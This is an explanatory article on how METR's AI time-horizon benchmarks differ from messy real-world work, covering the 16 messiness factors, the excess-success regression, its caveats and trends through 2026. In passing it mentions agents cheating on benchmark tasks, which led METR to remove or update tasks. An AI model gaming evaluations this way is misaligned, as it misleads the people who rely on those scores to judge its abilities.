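# Task Messiness and the Gap Between AI Benchmark Tasks and Real-World Work

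## What benchmark tasks leave out

Task messiness is a loose name for the features of ordinary work that AI benchmarks tend to leave out: vague goals, missing feedback, unwritten standards, other people, and surroundings that change during the work. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many recent ones test agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, a browser or a code editor. The best agents now complete benchmark tasks that take skilled people many hours. Their performance on ordinary work of the same length is much less clear, because the properties that make a task convenient for a benchmark may also make it easier for an agent.

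### A benchmark task and a work request

The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. In one of its tasks, the agent receives example files in JSON, a common text format for structured data. It must work out the rules for converting the data from one layout to another, then write a Python script that does the conversion. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) lists the task as taking a skilled human 56 minutes. METR builds such tasks from instructions, some starting files and a scoring function, a program that grades the result between 0 and 1 without human judgement. METR also had at least one person complete each task from the instructions provided, so an agent can rely on having the information it needs.

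The same paper contains a request from one of METR's internal software projects that also calls for a small change to data-handling code. It is titled "Reweighting in bootstrapping" and reads, "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." (Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing samples from the data.) The request identifies the fault but doesn't specify which weights should apply after each redraw or whether a quick patch will do. A colleague would presumably know both from having worked on the project. Such knowledge is tacit project context, meaning what the people on a project know about its code, conventions and aims but have not written down.

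Kwa and colleagues timed people on this request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, fixed the fault in 20 minutes. An outside contractor took 113 minutes. The maintainers graded the contractor's work by hand, as they would in a normal review, and gave it 0.25 out of 1, which meant it still needed changes before they could accept it. Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) scored zero on all five of their attempts. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about present agents, but the human comparison is still relevant. Across the handful of internal requests in the experiment, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, even though METR recruits its contractors from skilled professionals, so the measured length of a task depends heavily on who is timed.

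### The 50% time horizon

METR's headline measure is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. To obtain it, METR pays people to do the tasks, records how long the successful attempts take, runs each agent on the same tasks several times, and fits this formula:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the probability that a particular agent succeeds at a particular task, and *t* is the length of the task, normally the geometric mean time of successful human attempts. The agent's 50% horizon is *h*, and *β* sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates *h* and *β* for each agent from that agent's successes and failures. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so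 *p* = σ(0) = 1/2.

In the 2025 paper, the horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If the ratio is five, *β* is about 0.86 with natural logarithms. The agent's chance of success under the formula then falls gradually beyond its 50% horizon *h*, to 35% on a task twice as long as *h* and 12% on one ten times as long.

The 50% in a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who wants to hand over a two-hour job can't tell from the horizon which of these groups it belongs to.

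In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors wrote a note for METR to correct other misreadings of the measure. Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for four hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical examination of METR's chart, also defines the horizon without reference to the time the AI takes. The estimates are imprecise, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons also vary by field, and were 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen than on software and research tasks.

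According to the note, a 50% horizon of a given number of hours does not mean that people can delegate every shorter task, because some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

### Horizons at the end of 2026

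*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that measured horizons grew from about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

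METR's task suite has too few tasks that the best agents fail. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks shorter than that horizon and some longer, and the hardest in the suite take people about 30 hours. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more (METR, 2026). The lengths of many of these long tasks are estimated rather than measured by timing people, which is expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published by Faster, Please!, described the model as at the upper edge of the range. The suite can still show that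 such a model is better than its predecessors, but not by how much.

By September, METR had already begun using other kinds of tasks. Its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five, including a restricted version of a contest in training a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to assess. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

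*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure comes without a success rate or an interval, so it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

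### Five differences from real work

In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues set out five ways in which their tasks differ systematically from real ones.

- A program scores every task. This constrains the form a solution can take, and so tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for sensible value judgements. The JSON task has an output that a program can check. For the reweighting request, a maintainer had to read the code and decide.
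- No task involves other agents. The agent never has to coordinate with anyone, compete with anyone or predict what someone else will do.
- Resource limits are loose. Few of the tasks turn on making efficient use of something scarce, a common constraint in real work.
- Single mistakes rarely do lasting damage. In a chess game one blunder can greatly reduce the chance of winning, whereas on most of these tasks an agent can notice an error and try again. METR chose this partly to keep down the cost of the human attempts.
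- The environment stands still. Files and systems mostly change only when the agent acts on them, while a real project keeps moving as colleagues work on it.

METR also treats missing context as a serious limitation, though it is not on this list. On its time horizons page, METR compares the people whose completion times were used to measure task length to new hires or freelance contractors, who start with little or no knowledge of a project. Lee adds that at work it may be unclear which task needs doing, goals shift as a project goes on, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well.

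In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of these limitations and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. The list alone doesn't support that conclusion. Unrealistic tasks are a good reason to distrust the height of the curve as a forecast about jobs, but progress on them could still go along with progress on realistic ones, and whether it does has to be measured. Kwa and colleagues began to measure this by rating their tasks on 16 messiness factors, which are yes-or-no properties of hard real-world work.

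Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for those that pass a check. Any task that a program can score can therefore also be used for training, or may closely resemble tasks that are. The January note acknowledges that this makes it hard to build gradable tasks that do not overestimate real-world performance at all. If developers keep training mainly on checkable work, the gap between benchmark scores and performance on other work could widen even while both improve.

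### Three separate questions

Arguments about the gap between benchmark tasks and real work often conflate three questions that need separate answers: how large the gap is at a given date, whether it is closing, and whether an agent's success at a task makes the people who use the agent more productive.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to those figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as midpoints, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This is a crude calculation from four numbers, but if the benchmark figure of "about a working week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is about 18 times the October estimate.

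It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from messiness. If OpenAI's hours are those of its own researchers, who know the code, part of the difference comes from whose hours are counted, since METR's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors. A single number for the gap also hides differences between types of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

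Whether the gap is closing depends on rates of improvement. If performance on messy work lags by a factor of 18 but improves as fast as performance on benchmark work, the lag is a delay of about four doublings, or 15 months at the pace The Information reports. If it improves more slowly, the gap keeps widening and the delay has no fixed length. Ramez Naam takes the latter view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. He compares real-work data with extrapolations and a published scenario, so his evidence counts against the forecasts more directly than against METR's measurements. His argument also concerns reliable success, which can improve more slowly than success at the 50% level. In the rough fit above, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, but the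 October curve is flatter than the March one, so the 80% horizon grew much less.

Whether an agent makes someone more productive also depends on how much time that person spends using it. Suppose someone could do a task alone in *t* minutes, and spends *s* minutes instructing an agent, waiting for it and checking the result. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and after a failure the person does the whole task by hand. The expected time is then *s* + (1 − *p*)*t*, so the agent saves time only if *s* is less than *pt*. For an hour-long task at 50% success, the break-even point is 30 minutes of instructing, waiting and checking. This simplifies real use, where a failed attempt may leave something useful behind and the person may miss an error when checking. But it shows how an agent could do well on a benchmark and still slow its users down, as happened to experienced developers in one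 randomized trial. The January note likewise says that converting horizons into a speedup requires measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves.

Researchers have gathered several kinds of evidence on these questions. Some rate existing tasks for messiness and check whether success falls as messiness rises, but this method cannot isolate the cause. Experiments that change only the instructions can isolate it, but they are less realistic. Human reviews of finished code, simulated workplaces and paid freelance jobs come closer to ordinary work. Evidence on productivity comes from randomized trials, time records and the financial accounts of companies that have deployed agents.

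## Ratings of task messiness and agents' success

Megan Kinniment led METR's comparison of messiness ratings with agents' success, which appears in the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues. The aim was to estimate the messiness penalty, which is how far agents' success on messier tasks falls below what the tasks' length predicts.

### The 16 messiness factors

METR first listed 16 factors that it expected to represent ways real tasks may be harder than its own and to affect how well agents perform. Two internal contractors and one researcher then marked which factors each task had.

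The ratings cover two of METR's three sets of tasks. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The ratings exclude the third set, 66 tasks that take people 30 seconds or less. METR doesn't group the factors on its list, so the table below sorts them by kind and shortens their definitions.

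| Kind | Factor | A task has it if |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and scoring | Not purely automatic scoring | a program alone cannot settle the score |
| | Implicit generalizability required | a result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this |
| | Non-explicit scoring description | the agent lacks information about the scoring that would affect its choices |
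| | No provided verification mechanisms | the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer along the way |
| Mistakes and limits | Resource limited | success depends on careful use of something that runs out |
| | Not easily resettable | the agent cannot easily get back to the starting state |
| | Irreversible mistake available | a weaker-than-average human worker would have more than a 20% chance of doing lasting damage to the score in the first half of the work |
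| Surroundings | Dynamic environment | things that matter to success change even if the agent does nothing |
| | Difficult counterfactuals | the agent cannot easily tell whether it caused an effect |
| | Real-time coordination | the agent must work with others, or run several processes at once, in real time |
| | Suboptimal behavior exploited | an opponent takes advantage of the agent's weaknesses |
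| Origin and familiarity | Real-life source | the task comes from real work or represents it, and nobody has cut it down to something easier |
| | Information seeking required | the agent must gather facts that it could not know in advance |
| | Novel situation | an unusual constraint or property accounts for much of the difficulty |
| Changes to the agent | Self-modification required | the agent must alter itself or its tools, or make a new tool |
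| | Self-improvement required | the agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |

Some of the definitions are narrower than their names suggest. Implicit generalizability concerns the difference between what an instruction literally says and what it is meant to achieve. METR's example is a request to train a good small language model, with a target for accuracy. A model that takes a minute to produce each fragment of a word could hit the target, but nobody would want to use it. A scoring description counts as non-explicit only if it leaves the agent unsure what to do. A question about the number of days in March 2022 therefore does not qualify, even if it says little about scoring. Real-time coordination includes managing several training runs in parallel, but not monitoring a single one.

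To illustrate difficult counterfactuals, METR describes an agent trying to speed up a network of computers. The network occasionally suffers cascading slowdowns, which the instructions do not mention. If a slowdown follows one of the agent's changes, the agent has trouble telling whether the change caused it. The resource-limited factor covers tasks with a fixed number of guesses or queries. In two of the METR tasks that models found hardest for their length, the agent had to work out a hidden function and had reason to probe it sparingly.

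*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents that operate ordinary computer programs, has a clear example of a dynamic environment. In one task, the agent prepares a purchase order. While it is reading another request, a new chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and vendor constraints again. The agent treated the messages as irrelevant and did not update its plan.

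METR added up the factors to give each task a messiness score from 0 to 16. The mean was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. By comparison, METR guesses that "write a good research paper", a fairly common kind of professional work, would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

The 16 factors also omit tacit project context, which was probably the main obstacle for the contractor who attempted METR's reweighting request. "Information seeking required" comes closest, but it concerns facts that the agent can gather. METR did not publish a messiness score for the request. On a plain reading of the definitions, it would score perhaps four or five, since it came from real work, a person graded it, and it left the choice of weights open. That would be only a little above the suite's average, even though the contractor struggled with the request.

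### Excess success

Messier tasks tend to be longer, and agents do worse on longer tasks anyway, so a plain comparison of success rates would mix the two effects. METR allowed for length by comparing each model's actual success rate on a task, over about eight attempts, with the rate that its time-horizon curve predicts. The difference is the excess success:

excess success = observed success − success predicted from length

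If the curve predicts a 60% success rate and the model succeeds in two of eight attempts, its excess success is 25% − 60%, or −35 percentage points. METR plotted excess success against messiness score and fitted a straight line to the HCAST tasks. The slope was −0.081, so each additional messiness factor was associated with a drop of about 8.1 percentage points in mean success. Kwa and colleagues describe the line as an approximation meant to give an intuitive sense of the effect's size.

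The fit had an R² of 0.251, so messiness scores account for about a quarter of the variation in excess success between tasks, and other task properties and noise account for the rest. A score may therefore be useful for comparing large groups of tasks, but it is a poor guide to any single one. A rough calculation from the R² gives the slope a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 11 points per factor if the 97 tasks are treated as independent. They belong to 46 families of similar tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

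METR also found separate evidence that something besides length makes tasks hard for models in general. The success rates of pairs of models across tasks had an average correlation of 0.71, which fell to 0.38 after METR adjusted for task length. Different models therefore tend to do worse than length predicts on the same tasks. Messiness could be one reason, but so could any other shared difficulty, such as a topic on which all the models had little training data.

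In METR's chart of the messier half of the tasks, no model had a success rate above 30%. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result because those tasks are more realistic. He is right that the headline time horizon conceals a weak result, but the 30% figure reflects task length as well as messiness. It is also weak evidence about very messy work, because the whole suite had a mean messiness score of 3.2 and a maximum of 8, so even its messier half is quite clean. METR emphasized the trend, which was similar in both halves.

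### A worked example

The size of the effect is easier to judge using the time horizon. The following arithmetic is illustrative and does not describe any particular model.

Suppose that an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope of the success curve, *β*, at roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length. (This is the same steepness as the value of 0.86 given earlier for natural logarithms.) A one-hour task is one doubling shorter than the horizon, so the predicted success rate is

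σ(0.6 × log₂(120/60)) = σ(0.6) ≈ 65%

Assume that this prediction is right for a one-hour task of average messiness, with a score of 3.2. For a one-hour task with a score of 8, the highest in the suite, METR's line gives

65% − 8.1% × (8 − 3.2) ≈ 26%

On tasks of average messiness, an agent that succeeds at 26% of one-hour tasks would have a horizon of about 18 minutes. In this example, raising messiness from average to the highest in METR's suite therefore lowers success on one-hour tasks as much as cutting the horizon from two hours to 18 minutes, a factor of nearly seven.

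At a score of 12, in the middle of METR's range for a research paper, the same calculation gives an impossible success rate of −7%. The straight line reaches zero at a score of about 11. It also gives an impossible rate, 103%, for a 30-minute task with no messiness factors. The line can describe the middle of the data, but it cannot be right for the messiest work.

An obvious repair is to put the messiness score, *m*, inside the logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1:

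*p* = σ(0.6 × log₂(*h*/*t*) − 0.32 × (*m* − 3.2))

The 0.32 is chosen so that success falls by about 8 points per factor when it is near 50%, as in METR's line. Each factor then has the same effect as making the task about 45% longer. At a score of 8, the formula gives 28%, close to the straight line's 26%. At 12, the formula gives 10% and the line gives −7%, but METR rated no task above 8, so its data cannot show whether 10% is more accurate. Estimating success on research papers or similar work requires testing agents on such work.

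The 8.1% is also slightly ambiguous because the paper defines excess success in two ways. In the regression chart, it is the plain difference used here, but in an appendix it is that difference divided by the predicted rate. Under the second definition, a score of 8 would reduce the success rate from 65% to 39%, and the equivalent horizon would be about 37 minutes. The first definition is more likely to apply because the regression chart uses it, but anyone who quotes the 8.1% should still specify percentage points.

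### Reasons for caution about the slope

METR chose the factors partly because models at the time seemed to struggle with them. Its researchers had read through failed attempts and noticed that agents did badly without clear feedback or when they had to seek out information. METR put both problems on the list, then tested the list on much the same models. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the factors are "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". They also expected every factor to make tasks harder and included none that might give models an advantage. They therefore warn that the measured relationship may be stronger than it should be, and that adjustments for messiness may work less well for models released long before or after the analysis. The regression used models from 2023 to 2025, so the second warning now applies to every leading model.

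The link between messiness and length can also bias the slope in either direction. METR first fitted a curve predicting success from task length, then compared only the residuals with messiness. Where long tasks are also messy, this procedure attributes their shared effect to length, making the messiness slope too shallow. In a simple linear model with a correlation of 0.5 between messiness and length, the slope would be a quarter too small.

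However, human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and some of the difficulty it misses may be mistaken for an effect of messiness. METR bases a task's length only on successful human attempts, and often fewer than half of the attempts at longer tasks succeeded, so it thinks its lengths for these tasks may be underestimates. If people also fail more often on messy tasks, the recorded lengths of those tasks will be too short and the predicted success rates for agents too high. Agents will then do worse than predicted even if messiness hinders them no more than it hinders people.

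*TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, gives another reason to doubt human time as a measure of difficulty. Across eight models, the number of commands in a person's solution predicted agents' success better than the time the person took. For example, compiling a large program can take hours, but the agent only has to issue the right command and wait. The length curve also rests on few tasks in the range of the worked example. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original suite had estimated lengths between one and four hours.

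Messiness may also add to a task's length, because a vague goal or a lack of feedback slows people down too. If a messy detail doubles the time a person needs and hurts the agent only as much as a doubling of length normally would, the agent's excess success does not change. The messiness penalty therefore measures only how much harder messiness is on agents than on people, and the total effect of messiness on agents is larger.

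The equal weights are arbitrary as well. A task gains one point for an unusual constraint and one point for requiring the agent to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks, though the second is far more demanding. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents with different parts of their instructions weakened. Vague or missing goals lowered the rate of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Vague or missing constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but reduced compliance with those constraints by 73 points. An equally weighted sum would count both as the same amount of messiness. However, METR could not have estimated 16 separate weights with any precision from only 97 tasks.

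In practice, the score mainly reflects the factors that are common in the suite. METR's list of factors covers the five differences from real work described earlier, but those features are rare or absent in its tasks, so the slope of 8.1 points is very weak evidence of their effects. For instance, teamwork could lower an agent's success rate by much more than 8 points or not at all, and the regression would look about the same.

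Naam attributes this narrow range to the need for mechanical scoring, which pushes benchmark designers towards clear-cut tasks. *The length of horizons* makes a related objection to using the ratings to defend METR's choice of tasks. Comparing tasks within a suite cannot show how agents would do on the kinds of task that METR left out. More careful rating would not remove this selection effect.

Finally, a correlation between messiness and failure across tasks doesn't show that messiness causes the failures, because tasks with many messiness factors may also come from fields in which models are weak. Success varies a lot by field. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October 2026 OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks in building research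 infrastructure. These differences don't obviously match differences in messiness, since communication involves other people and software infrastructure is often easy to test. The communication tasks may have been shorter. To measure the effect of one property, researchers have to change only that property. For example, when METR scrambled the file names in one task, people took longer but OpenAI's o1 model succeeded more often.

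### Later rating schemes

METR's ratings describe its suite as it was in 2025, so their mean of 3.2 may no longer be accurate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still quotes that mean, but also reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53 in January 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), most of the removals and updates dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks on which agents could easily cheat.

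*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a study of why agents are much stronger on some tasks than on others, is the closest successor to METR's exercise. A language model, GPT-5.4, rated each HCAST and RE-Bench task on about 25 yes-or-no factors, working inside the task with the same tools as an agent attempting it. Most of the factors describe things that should help an agent, such as being able to check its exact score easily, being able to recover easily from mistakes, or the task's similarity to those on which developers train models. The study compared individual factors, rather than a single combined score, with the gap between agents' actual success and the success predicted from task length. This gap was averaged over two newer OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6).

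The results were mostly null. Before the full analysis, the author had named the three factors that seemed most promising. One of them, following a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, was whether a task was both easy to check and solvable without new ideas. All three factors had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was in the opposite direction from the one expected. In a wider set of factors, only whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew had a significant effect in the expected direction, and that effect was barely significant on one of three measures.

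This weakens the case for applying METR's slope to current models, but it doesn't refute the 2025 result, because several factors can have a visible combined effect even if each is weak. Newer models also leave less room for improvement. With a 12-hour horizon and the slope used above, predicted success on a one-hour task is already 90%, so a helpful property can add at most 10 percentage points. The author also suspects flaws in the method, because GPT-5.4's ratings had only limited spot checks and models that cheated scored zero even on tasks they might have solved honestly. The author still believes that agents' strengths are uneven, and guesses that they depend mainly on how close a task is to the training data and whether an agent can improve its answer in small, measurable steps.

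*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses GPT-4o to rate how much a question demands of the system answering it, on separate scales from 0 to 5. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the resulting collection as 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, each rated on 18 scales. That is enough data to estimate how much each demand matters instead of assuming equal weights, and researchers can use the ratings to predict success on individual questions. But the scales measure the thinking and knowledge that a written question requires, so they are less suited to the features that make work messy for an agent, such as surroundings that change during the task or mistakes that it cannot undo.

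Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the change and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

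## Comparisons over time: whether the messiness penalty is shrinking

The slope of 8.1 points per factor comes from pooling models from 2023 to 2025, so it can't show whether the penalty changed. Kwa and colleagues split their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks into a messier and a cleaner half and tracked success rates in each from January 2023 to May 2025. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves. Success rates were lower in the messier half, but the researchers found no sign of a plateau or much slower improvement there.

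The paper's checks on more realistic tasks found little evidence of slower progress, but they do not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work that would have to be automated to replace software engineers.

### Equal gains in percentage points

The messiness penalty can shrink when measured in percentage points of success but grow when measured in task length, or the reverse. This can happen because success rates follow an S-shaped curve, so gaining a point takes more improvement near 0% or 100% than in the middle. Going from 5% to 10% takes about as much improvement in an agent's time horizon as going from 50% to 68%.

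The table gives three invented cases. In each case, both halves gain 40 points. The last column converts success rates into horizons using the same slope as earlier, 0.6 per doubling of task length.

| Success on cleaner tasks | Success on messier tasks | Cleaner horizon divided by messier horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 70% | 5% to 45% | falls from 11 to 3 |
| 40% to 80% | 20% to 60% | stays at 3 |
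| 55% to 95% | 30% to 70% | rises from 3 to 11 |

The same headline result therefore fits a shrinking, constant or growing penalty, depending on the initial success rates in the two halves. On HCAST tasks of all lengths, GPT-4 averaged 23% and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, averaged 65%. Success on the shorter tasks was presumably higher, which would put the real figures closest to the middle row, but that is a guess from averages. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct failed every task in the messier half, and a model can improve a good deal on that and still fail them all, so the measure would miss the improvement.

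The comparison also rests on few tasks. The two suites have 104 tasks between them, and messier tasks tend to be longer, so well under half of the 104 can be both messier and under an hour long. Kwa and colleagues note that very few short tasks have a high messiness score. If there were 20 messier and 30 cleaner tasks under an hour, and gains varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points, the 95% interval for the difference between the two average gains would be about 23 points either way. True gains of 30 points on messier tasks and 50 on cleaner ones could then have shown up as 40 and 40.

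METR also measured progress over time on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, against 143 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024, so progress on real code was, if anything, faster. But the benchmark's problems were filtered to be well specified and checkable by a program, which removes much of the mess. The human times were also estimates, and some were far too low. METR paid people to do four of the problems labelled as taking under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the times for easy problems makes the older, weaker models look worse than they were, which exaggerates the growth.

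### Witkin's objection

The 40-point rise helps to interpret the 30% ceiling on the messier half, the figure Witkin thinks METR should have led with. Success rates can't be negative, so the best models must have reached at least 40% on the messier tasks under an hour. If the 30% ceiling covers the same models, they did much worse than 30% on the longer messy tasks.

There is little dispute that AI systems perform worse on messier tasks, but low success at one date doesn't show how performance is changing over time. Kwa and colleagues name much lower performance on messier tasks as a limitation of the systems they tested. They also write that the differences between their tasks and real ones cast doubt on whether the rapid gains will generalize, and that accurate forecasts may need more realistic benchmarks.

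Another of Witkin's criticisms is more relevant to the trend. About 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which models may have memorized in training. Witkin could match 35 of the 46 task families in METR's study to descriptions of their contents. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks without public solutions. He points out that memorization would raise success on some tasks and not others.

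Public tasks could bias the comparison in either direction, depending on whether they fall mostly in the messier or the less messy half. Tasks drawn from real life earn a messiness point, and they may also be the most likely to have solutions online. If so, newer models could have improved on the messier half partly by memorizing answers, which would hide a growing penalty. If most of the public tasks are clean exercises, memorization would instead make the penalty for newer models look too large.

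Witkin is more concerned about METR's human completion times, which come from roughly three people per task, recruited largely through METR employees' professional networks and paid by the hour. This is a serious problem for the headline time horizons, but it matters less for the split between messier and less messy tasks, because each task stays in the same half throughout and the human times are used only to sort tasks by length.

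### A constant delay or slower growth

On one reading, messiness divides an agent's horizon by a fixed factor *k*, whatever the date. If horizons double every *D* days, agents reach a given length on messy tasks later than on clean ones by

delay = *D* × log₂ *k*

In the previous section's worked example, the penalty for going from average messiness to the highest in METR's suite was a factor of nearly seven, or about 2.8 doublings. In January 2026, METR estimated doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, progress would make up the penalty in 8 to 12 months. At the original paper's doubling time of 207 days, it would have taken 19 months, so the delay can shrink as progress speeds up even if the factor stays constant. For work as messy as a research paper, the factor could be much larger than seven.

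On the other reading, horizons double more slowly on messy work than on clean work. If they double every six months on messy tasks and every four on clean ones, the same sevenfold gap grows to 28-fold in two years. The time by which messy work lags behind clean work would also grow, from about 17 months for the horizon agents have on clean work today to 29 months for the horizon they reach on clean work in two years.

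Forecasts depend far more on which reading is right than on the exact size of *k*. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, horizons would reach one working month in 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

Some evidence from real work weakly favours slower growth there than on benchmarks. The rough fit to OpenAI's internal research tasks given earlier had the 50% horizon doubling about every five months, against a reported 3.6 months on benchmark tasks. At those rates, the gap would nearly double each year, but both numbers are very imprecise, and a fit to four success rates can't distinguish five months from 3.6.

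Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The horizons projected from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. If the messiness penalty is constant, a factor of 33 is five doublings, or 15 to 22 months. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible, which makes the comparison fairer to the agents but removes some of the messiness. Google published figures for only one period, so his case for a widening gap rests on OpenAI's data, mainly on four months of it.

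On METR's tasks, horizons at 80% success grew at practically the same pace as horizons at 50%, doubling every 204 and 207 days. In OpenAI's data, the 80% horizon seems to have grown much less than the 50% one. A fixed share of impossible requests would not explain this. If 10% of requests were bound to fail, the 80% horizon would be about half as long, but it would grow just as fast. Slower growth suggests that some kind of failure on short, ordinary jobs is declining more slowly than others as models improve. However, the OpenAI data cover only four months, and OpenAI revised its method for the November report.

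### Training on tasks that a program can check

The usual explanation for slower progress on messy work is that reinforcement learning favours tasks that a program can score. Software tests can grade thousands of attempts with little effort. Choosing a new research direction, an example Newsroom America takes from MIT Technology Review, has no comparable test because success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

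Progress on checkable problems has been fast. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that in the first ten months of 2025, the best score rose from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions. Most of these gains came without larger training runs, and by then the developers of all major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. But the hypothesis is also that progress on uncheckable work has been slower, which these scores don't measure.

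METR raised the same concern in its review of Anthropic's internal data, published in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. If progress on messy work had not sped up at all, the gap would now be growing almost as fast as performance on messy work.

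METR's 2025 split is a poor test of this mechanism because most of it predates reasoning models, which are trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Lee dates OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, to December 2024. The split ends in May 2025, so about 23 of its 28 months came before the kind of training that is supposed to widen the gap. Equal gains over that period don't rule out a gap that opened later.

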